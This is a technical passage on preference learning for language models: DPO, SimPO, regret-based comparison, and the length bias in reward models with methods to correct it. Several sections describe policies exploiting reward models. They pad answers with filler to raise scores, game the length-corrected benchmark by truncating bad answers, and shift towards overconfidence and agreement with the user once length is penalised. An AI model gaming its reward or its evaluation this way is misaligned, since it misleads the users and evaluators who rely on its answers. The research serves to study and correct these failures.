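The token scores can also locate mistakes. *From r to Q* takes a summary that mentions a $38,000 job offer for an entry-level position and changes the offer to $250,000 for a management position. The trained model gave low scores to the altered words and scored the rest much as before. The paper shows only a few such examples, so it is unclear how reliable this is.

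### Whether people judge reward or regret

Both derivations assume that judges compare total rewards. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, judges instead compare how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the inevitable crash. In the second, the car also heads for the wall but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

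If actions always have the same results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)].

The doomed car ends in a terrible position, so its regret is high. The escaping car starts in a terrible position and does as well as it can from there, so its regret is zero.

To test this on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the delivery-vehicle task, with rewards expressed in dollars. Each worker drove the vehicle and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 workers. The average cross-entropy loss on new judgements was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave the worker's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing.

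The advantage is small, and neither model predicted individual choices well. A more specific test supports regret more clearly, because among pairs with the same gap in summed reward, workers still tended to prefer the clip in which the vehicle's prospects had improved more. The regret model also needed fewer human judgements to produce a near-optimal policy.

Under the regret account, judges must be able to recognize a good decision, and they should disregard luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even when the ticket wins and the reward is high, but some judges will prefer the clip with the winnings.

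### Training a robot policy without a reward model

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) offers another way to skip the reward model, based on regret. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. In this setting, the negative regret of an action equals α log π(action), where π is the best policy and α sets the weight on variety. A clip's score is the discounted sum of these values, and the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores trains the policy directly.

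This also removes the constant that comparisons between equal-length clips cannot determine, because adding the same amount to the log-probability of every action would mean the probabilities no longer add up to 1.

Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, using 64-step clips. They compared it with a method that learns a reward first and then trains a policy from recorded data. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks if the robot observed positions directly, and the two methods were about equal if it observed images. Contrastive preference learning ran 1.6 times as fast with images and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

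A program supplied these labels by estimating regret, so they fit the method's assumptions exactly. Results with real people were mixed. On four walking and hopping data sets with 100 or 500 comparisons, the method scored 109 to Preference Transformer's 87 on one, 48 to its 77 on another, and about the same on the other two. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the data set with the worst result followed fixed rules that had little to do with regret.

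### Two answers to the same prompt

The two accounts are equivalent for two complete answers to the same prompt. V(start) is the same for both answers, and V(end) is zero because nothing follows the end token, so the difference in regret is the difference in summed reward with the sign reversed. Knox and colleagues note this equivalence as a special case, and it is the standard case for language models. Hejna and colleagues accordingly derive DPO as a special case of their own method, in which each clip is a single action, the whole response.

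The accounts differ again when a judge sees something unfinished. A story continuation that stops after 24 tokens may be dull on its own but set up a good next scene. A chatbot's clarifying question may be worth little until the user answers it. Someone judging one turn of a long conversation may consider where the conversation is heading, which the summed reward over that turn would not include. Hejna and colleagues saw multi-turn dialogue as a promising use of their method, but in 2023 they knew of no data set with comparisons of that kind.

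### How a sum can favour the longer text

Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and another has 300. Every token in both has a log-ratio log(π/ρ) of 0.05, so the policy makes each one about 5% more likely than the reference model does. With β = 0.1, the sums are

0.1 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.5 and 0.1 × 300 × 0.05 = 1.5.

The difference is 1, so DPO's implicit reward predicts that a judge will prefer the longer answer with probability 0.73. If we divide each sum by the number of tokens, both answers score 0.005 and the probability falls to 0.50.

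This resembles the survival bias of a robot that earns a positive reward at every step, but log-ratios are more constrained. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so a policy can't make every possible token more likely. Whether the log-ratios in a text are mostly positive depends on where the text came from.

At a position with two possible tokens, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The log-ratios are then 0.18 and −0.22. Their average is −0.02 if the reference model generates the token and +0.02 if the policy does. So when the two models differ like this at every position, longer texts from the reference model tend to get lower totals and longer texts from the policy tend to get higher ones, even if the policy has learned nothing about length.

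The negative average also explains why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. *From r to Q* shows that the implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's texts, must fall below zero once the policy differs from the reference model. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, so the probability of those responses has to fall on average. The loss still decreases because the probability of the rejected responses falls further.

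### Longer answers after training

Park and colleagues measured how much answers grow. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two public collections of human comparisons, one of chatbot dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. The preferred texts were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything the judges had compared. Weaker penalties produced longer answers.

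The penalized objective can turn a mild preference into a large change in the policy. If judges value each extra token at 0.005 points, they will prefer an answer that is 100 tokens longer, and otherwise equal, 62% of the time. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the longer answer by exp(0.5/β), which is 2.7 for β = 0.5 and 148 for β = 0.1. Reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same best policy, so this amplification is not specific to DPO or its sum over tokens.

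Park and colleagues looked for the cause of the length bias in the implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained models wrote. They conclude that the bias emerges when the policy moves beyond the data, as it does with separately trained reward models.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two correlations are weaker evidence for it than they seem. For any policy, the implicit reward tends to grow with the length of the policy's own texts, as in the example with two tokens, so some of the 30% to 46% would appear even without a learned preference for long answers. The doubling of length is stronger evidence.

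Searching for the most probable answer instead of sampling one makes the problem worse. *From r to Q* used beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. With five candidates, the share of summaries that GPT-4 chose over the human favourite rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and GPT-4 chose them less often, even though it tends to choose longer texts.

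Repeated rounds of training can compound such biases. In iterative versions of DPO, the model writes new pairs of answers, a program labels them, and training continues on the result. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that the model's answers drifted further from the original mix of human preferences with each round. In the version they build on, the labels come from the implicit reward. Since that reward tends to be higher for longer texts by the same policy, some growth in length is to be expected. To keep the mix of preferred features constant, they write those features, such as conciseness or vividness, into the model's instructions. This also reduced length bias, although they had not designed it for that.

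Unlike the human judges in the Atari experiments, a labelling program that shares the policy's bias can't correct it.

### Charging for each token

The most direct correction subtracts a fixed amount α for every token. Park and colleagues add this charge to the penalized objective and repeat the derivation of DPO. The reward becomes

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x) + α · length(y),

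and the only change to the loss is an extra α · [length(w) − length(l)] inside σ.

Suppose α = 0.01, the preferred answer has 300 tokens, and the other has 100. The extra term is then 2, so before any training the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.88. The first update has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.5 without the extra term. If the judge had preferred the 100-token answer, the weight would be 0.88. Comparisons in which the judge chose the shorter answer therefore influence training most.

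The length penalty kept answers close to the length of the supervised model's, and GPT-4, as the judge, rated them about as highly as the much longer answers from ordinary DPO. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the supervised model's. After that, its answers grew longer but its win rate did not improve. The version with the penalty kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

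A stronger penalty for departing from the reference model also shortens answers, but it discourages every kind of change, including useful ones, whereas the length penalty discourages only length. Park and colleagues compared runs with a strong reference penalty to runs with a weak one plus the length penalty, matched for average length. The runs with the length penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries.

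The length penalty is the same for every extra token, so ten unnecessary tokens count equally in a one-line reply and in a 2,000-token tutorial. It isn't reduced when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation. Stiennon and colleagues' correction for summaries used the ratio of the two lengths, which may work better for texts of very different sizes. Someone also has to choose α. If judges preferred the longer answers because they were more complete, the penalty also removes some of that completeness.

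*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the data. This is plausible because long answers move the loss more. If an update raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01, the total rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 3 for a 300-token one. The paper reduces the effect of length alone by changing how DPO computes the likelihood of a response. With this change, answers became 10% to 40% shorter and performance improved.

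### Averaging instead of summing

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the sum with an average and drop the reference model. A response's score is

β · log π(y|x) / length(y),

which is β times the average log-probability of its tokens. Askell and colleagues had already averaged log-probabilities in 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, to compare texts of different lengths.

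Without a reference model, the objective needs some correction for length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the log-probability of a 100-token answer is −69 and that of a 300-token answer is −208. When judges prefer the longer answer, a model trained on summed token log-probabilities has to raise that answer's probability enormously to rank it above the shorter one. In DPO, the reference model also gives long texts low probabilities, so dividing by its probabilities cancels most of this effect.

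SimPO's loss also subtracts a margin γ from the difference in scores, so the preferred response must score γ higher than the rejected one before the formula gives even odds. With β = 2 and γ = 1, its average log-probability must be 0.5 higher than the rejected response's.

Meng and colleagues compared several methods on AlpacaEval 2, after tuning each one. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

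| Starting model | Before training on comparisons | DPO | DPO with a charge per token | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

SimPO did best with all four models, while the penalty per token made little difference to three of them. When Meng and colleagues replaced SimPO's average with a sum, its results on the two Mistral models fell to 11.9% and 19.1%, below DPO's, and the generated text was long and repetitive. Removing the margin instead lowered the results less, to 16.8% and 30.9%.

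They also measured the correlation between the length of a text and its average log-probability under each trained model. It was 0.82 for SimPO with a sum, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But a higher correlation didn't necessarily mean longer answers. DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, and sometimes slightly shorter. With the Llama-3 instruct model, answers averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO.

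So DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. In that experiment, the model wrote the training pairs and an automatic ranker labelled them, whereas Park and colleagues used human comparisons. We also can't attribute SimPO's advantage over DPO to averaging alone, since SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin. A version of DPO with averaged log-ratios would have been a cleaner test of averaging.

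### What the average loses

Dividing by length does not always prevent length bias, because predictable filler raises the average log-probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore goes too far when it states that the division prevents this bias. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.7, adding 100 tokens of stock phrases at −0.1 each raises the average to −0.4. With β = 2 and no margin, the padded answer is preferred to the original with a probability of 0.65. SimPO trains on fixed pairs, so the model cannot pad its answers to raise the score, but the same score would be risky as a reward in reinforcement learning.

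Averaging also makes a token's weight depend on the length of the text. A false statement in a 300-token answer counts a third as much as the same statement in a 100-token answer. This stops long texts from dominating training, but it also reduces the effect of a single serious error in a long text.

Because SimPO averages over tokens, its score no longer follows from the penalized objective. DPO's score is the reward for which the trained policy would be optimal, but that result depends on the logarithm of the whole response's probability. SimPO also has no reference model, so nothing in its loss stops the policy from drifting away from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed reasonably close anyway, which they attribute partly to small training steps and varied data. They acknowledge that it could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. *The Hitchhiker's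 Guide to Agentic AI* also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training. However, SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory use by about 10% in Meng and colleagues' tests.

### A bias that all the judges share

Both the penalty and the average apply a rule that the designers chose in advance. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) instead estimates the bias from the judgements. For each annotator, a number θ measures how much they favour a given attribute, such as length. If only one response in a pair counts as long, the loss adds θ to that response's score. Training fits these numbers and the policy together, so θ can account for choices explained by the annotator's preference for length.

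They prove that the judgements are enough to work out how the annotators' biases differ from one another, but not how large the biases are on average, provided that enough annotators judged the same pairs. Suppose every annotator favours long answers by one point. The model predicts the same choices whether length is worth one point in the reward and every θ is zero, or length is worth nothing and every θ is one, so we can't determine from any number of comparisons whether long answers are better or everyone is biased towards them.

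Training must still arrive at one of these solutions. By default, BA-DPO attributes the shared preference to the annotators, and the policy produces long answers about as often as the reference model. Developers can instead set a target rate for long answers.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this on 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, counting a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, without moving further from the reference model or lowering the judged quality. This suggests that much of the added length did not improve the answers. But the default treats the reference model's tendencies as correct, and if that model was too brief, the same correction would limit an improvement that readers wanted.

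## Length bias in reward models for chatbots

Stiennon and colleagues capped summaries at 48 tokens to reduce how much length distorted their results. Chatbots have no such cap, and several groups noticed that training them on comparisons made their answers longer. Most treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the apparent improvement was due to length.

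They used three collections of comparisons:

- **WebGPT:** people compared long answers to general questions, in 19,600 pairs.
- **Stack:** 100,000 pairs of answers came from technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counted as the better one.
- **RLCD:** a language model wrote 40,000 pairs of chat replies. The worse reply in each pair came from a prompt with an added instruction, for instance to be unhelpful.

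For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model that gives one score per answer. They then used PPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on those scores.

### How much of the improvement was length

To separate the effect of length from other changes, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into 20-token ranges. They compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group, then averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. This average would be zero if PPO had only replaced typical short answers with typical long ones. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups.

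They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer gets 0.5, regardless of content. The win rates in the table are the share of comparisons in which simulated judges built from OpenAI's models chose the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

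| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens after PPO, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Tokens after PPO, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |

On WebGPT and Stack, PPO changed the lengths so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after training, so the 2% and 53% are less certain. When the penalty for diverging from the reference model was tripled, the shares were 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD, so length still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack may differ because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

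The simulated judges may themselves favour long answers, but this doesn't fully explain why the length-only reward succeeded. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-only policy won 56% with 118 tokens. Without the penalty for diverging from the reference model, the length-only policy wrote 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. In their experiment, the learned rewards added little to what a length target and this penalty could achieve.

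They then tried to keep answers from growing longer by changing PPO. They strengthened the penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted points for length, and left long answers out of training. In every run that worked, answers still ended up longer than the starting model's, and they won only 41% to 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's answers. In several runs the reward failed to rise. These results suggested that the reward model was the main cause of the added length.

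### Judges, data and reward models

A reward model can acquire a length bias in three ways. The judges may like long answers for their own sake, the preferred answers in the data may be longer for some other reason, or the reward model may rely on length more than the data justify.

The clearest evidence about judges concerns AI judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied the AlpacaEval benchmark, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. Prompting the baseline model to be concise gave it a 22.9% win rate against its own normal answers, while prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but such a large swing from one instruction suggests that the judge was partly rewarding length. The benchmark's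 designers originally didn't correct for length because human judges showed similar biases in their data.

The longer answer is the preferred one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The imbalance is largest in RLCD, where the labels came from the instructions given to the model rather than from a judge. A model told to be unhelpful presumably writes less.

The reward models relied on length more than these percentages suggest. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt and found 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT, even though its data had the weakest length imbalance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after they balanced the data by length.

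They also tracked how the reward model scored each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the two scores stayed almost equal. Where the model was confident, it usually gave the longer answer the higher score, even when that was wrong. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn in otherwise difficult data, much like the joint speeds that misled the reward model for the simulated Reacher arm.

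*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) offers further evidence from a dataset in which preferred texts averaged 623 tokens and rejected texts 707. A reward model trained on this dataset still gave higher scores to longer answers on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.533. This is less conclusive than the RLCD result, because a few very long rejected texts could account for the averages, and longer answers on the benchmark may have been better.

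### When length is part of quality

A longer answer is better when the extra words give readers something they want. Li and colleagues point out that developers tell annotators to choose informative answers, which are usually longer. If a reward model gives a low score to a recipe that leaves out the oven temperature, the reason is the missing temperature, not the recipe's length.

To detect length bias, one therefore has to vary length while keeping fixed whatever should determine the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems, generating a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer for each. They require a reward model to choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. Scores may still be related to length in general.

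This standard is reasonable for mathematics but harder to apply to requests for travel advice, where the user may want more detail.

A correlation between length and reward across many prompts can also be misleading. An essay should be longer than the answer to a question about a date, and a reward model may score all the essays higher without harm. Score differences between prompts don't change the best policy, which depends on how the reward model compares answers to the same prompt.

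### Correcting the evaluation

If the judge in a benchmark favours long answers, developers can improve their results by making a model wordier. Dubois and colleagues correct for this much as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries, by fitting a formula to the judge's choices and then setting the difference in length to zero. In simplified notation, the formula is

P(model beats baseline) = σ(q + b · tanh(D / s) + d).

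Here q is the model's quality relative to the baseline, D is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and b measures how strongly length affects the judge. The term d accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. Because tanh levels off, an extra 100 words matter less when an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. Setting D to zero and averaging over all 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

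If q is −0.5, b is 1, d is 0, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the formula gives a 57% chance of winning. Setting D to zero lowers the chance to 38%.

After this correction, the baseline model's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers. The correction also brought the model ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence is modest (p = 0.07). Arena users may like long answers too, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge favored length more than they did.

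The correction can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4 and cut most of the bad ones to a few characters. The formula then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Discouraging large values of b reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

Like Park and colleagues' length penalty, the correction can also take credit away from longer answers that cover more.

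### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy for length bias in a reward model is to remove the imbalance from its training data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. If the preferred answer was, for example, 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the extra pairs.

On Stack, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. But the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 53%, little better than guessing, and on RLCD the policy lost to ordinary PPO.

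Another remedy was to add training pairs in which an answer to the given prompt is preferred to an answer to a different prompt. These pairs reward relevance, which length can't predict. Correlations between reward and length fell to 0.35–0.43 with no loss of accuracy, but only the Stack policy improved.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, balance their data only partly and subtract a length penalty from the score, both during training and when they use the reward model. In theory this has no effect, because the network can learn a raw score that rises with length and cancels the penalty.

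### Splitting the score in two

A length term is more useful if developers include it during training and drop it afterwards. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do this with a reward model that has two output layers, one for quality and one for length. Training combines three losses:

1. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of the two outputs, so together they have to explain the judges' choices.
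2. A second loss is the size of the correlation between the quality output and length, minus the correlation between the length output and length. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.7 give −0.3, while the ideal values of 0 and 1 give −1.
3. A third loss pushes the weights of the two layers to be perpendicular, so that they draw on different features of the text.

Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output. In tests on human comparisons of chatbot answers, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred those from policies trained with *ODIN* to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

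However, some length bias remained. Human judges had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. *ODIN* matched their choice in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter answer. The ordinary reward model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. *ODIN* therefore scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A reward model's scores can thus have almost no correlation with length across all prompts and still clearly favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

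### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length and changes gradually with it. They also assume that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. The correction has four steps:

1. Score a large set of answers and record their lengths.
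2. For any given length, take the answers closest to it in length and fit a straight line to their scores, giving the closest answers the most weight.
3. Refit the line several times, giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from it.
4. Subtract the line's value at that length from the score.

Suppose an answer of 1,000 characters scores 3.0 and one of 2,000 characters scores 3.4. If typical scores at those lengths are 2.0 and 2.8, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 1.0 and 0.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

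Across 33 reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Together, the correction and a small length penalty raised average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.11 points. The penalty alone left a correlation of 0.209, partly because reward models use different scales, so a penalty that suits one may be far too weak for another. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. Compared with using uncorrected scores, this raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model.

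The method's main weakness is its assumption about quality. If longer answers in the data really are better on average, the curve includes that advantage and the correction removes it.

### Removing information about length

*ODIN* penalizes only linear correlation, so a nonlinear dependence on length could remain. Li and colleagues instead try to reduce how much information the reward model's internal representation carries about length, measured by the mutual information between the two.

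The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers before it computes a score. For each training pair, the method subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. A small classifier then predicts from the difference whether the preferred answer is longer. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model to predict the judges' choices while making the classifier's task harder.

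The penalty on the reward model is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to a pair's correct label, minus the average log-probability it gives to labels drawn from all pairs in the batch. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half of the pairs and the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The penalty is then log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1), or 1.10. If the classifier can't predict the label and gives both options a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero.

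The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. One reason may be that the classifier predicts which answer is longer but not by how much. Still, a Llama model trained on these rewards with PPO averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% before PPO and 63.3% with a widely used public reward model. More than three quarters of the gain over the starting model came from one benchmark, the trivia test TriviaQA. On another benchmark, answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

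### Reward models that penalize long answers

By 2026, developers of leading reward models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on the mathematics problems described above. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the wordy ones 477, and the incorrect ones 184.

An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, apparently as a result of attempts to remove the first one. They were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy.

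Their correction acts on the reward model's internal representation. They average the representations of the wordy correct answers and subtract the average for the concise ones, which gives a direction that corresponds to wordiness. Before computing a score, the corrected model removes the part of each answer's representation that lies along this direction. Because the method doesn't assume that long answers score too high, it can correct a bias toward either long or short answers.

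On the broader benchmark RewardBench 2, the older model's correlation with length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For one of the newer models it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as expected when a penalty on long answers weakens. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same approach failed for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models scored it above the right one in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce these errors without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems.

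### Replacing one bias with another

Two months later, several of the same researchers tested what happens when a policy trains on a corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a leading reward model's scores, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each version four times.

Answers averaged 170 tokens with the strongest penalty, compared with 204 without a penalty. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy did not change during training, so the penalty caused the decline.

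Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Training can no longer raise the reward through length, so it reinforces another feature that the reward model overvalues. Confidence is a likely candidate because expressions of doubt take up tokens and tend to lower the score. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. However, the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the answer.

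They also retested Huang and colleagues' fitted curve on five reward models, using each to pick the best of many answers to a prompt. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the bias was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, the same four models favoured longer answers more strongly than before, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

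The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably predict whether a correction will help, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In the proof's example, a reward model adds up length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are unrelated in the test data, so the test results are the same in every case, but the correction's effect on the trained policy depends on how the features are related in the reference model's own texts. Removing length improves quality if longer texts tend to be worse there, and lowers it if they tend to be better.

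Developers therefore need to examine the answers a policy produces after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference models and tracking confidence and agreement with the user as well as length and correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Even the recommended tests can detect substitution only in the features developers chose to measure.

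## Learning rewards from written demonstrations

Companies often have records of good answers but no comparisons between answers. A customer service department, for instance, may keep its best agents' chats without having recorded which of two replies was better. Fine-tuning on such examples is behavioural cloning, which produces a policy but no reward. With a reward, developers could keep training the model on its own answers, or have it write several and use the reward to pick the best.

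Some researchers build comparisons by assuming which texts are better. Others train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own text and use the classifier's output as the reward.

### Ranking demonstrations above the model's text

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, assume that the answer in a fine-tuning data set is always better than the model's own. In their method, SPIN, the model answers each prompt in the data set, and the DPO loss trains it to prefer the data set's answer to its own. The reference model is the version that wrote the model's answers. The process then repeats with new answers from the newly trained model.

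In one example, the prompt was a question about how people in Southampton commute. Before SPIN, the model gave exact, probably made-up percentages, while the data set's answer included a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model described the options without percentages.

The experiments started from a model with 7 billion parameters already trained on the same data. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further imitation learning added less than one point. After two rounds, the SPIN model outperformed a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4.

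The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second and approached zero by the last. The theory predicts this. If training finds the optimum in each round, the new probability of a response is proportional to

old probability × (probability in the data / old probability)^(1/λ),

where λ has the same role as β in DPO. Suppose an answer makes up 80% of the data for a prompt, and the model writes it 20% of the time. With λ = 2, that share rises to 50%, then 67%, then 74%, and never passes 80%.

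The assumption that the answer in the data is better than the model's fails whenever the two are equally good, which happens more often as the model improves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed data set limits performance. They call the data human-annotated, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the limit in this experiment was the ability of those models.

SPIN used 50,000 prompts, while *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method meant to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten examples. DITTO ranks the demonstrations above all of the model's text, and text from later versions of the model above text from earlier ones. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the newest version's text, 20% compare a demonstration with an older version's text, and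 10% compare text from two versions of the model.

Ranking later versions above earlier ones assumes that training keeps improving the model. Brown and colleagues made the same assumption when they ranked robot runs by age. Shaikh and colleagues can't guarantee this but found that it usually held. On texts by particular authors, DITTO's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's and 20 points higher than SPIN's. It also beat fine-tuning by 12 points in a study where 16 people supplied emails they had edited themselves.

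### Ranking models by size and prompt

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, ranked answers by the model and prompt that produced them. They assumed that larger models write better answers, and that more or better example conversations in the prompt improve the answers. They used five combinations of model and prompt to answer each of 10,000 questions. They ranked answers from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written examples highest, and answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with a single ordinary example lowest.

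The researchers tested these assumptions by having GPT-4 compare each combination's answers with those of Alpaca, another chatbot, in 160 comparisons. With ordinary examples, the 7-billion model won 12 times whether it had one example or three, so the order of the lowest two combinations in the ranking was probably close to random. The quality of the examples mattered more than the size of the model. With the carefully written examples, the 7-billion model won 52 times, compared with 39 for the 30-billion model with five ordinary ones.

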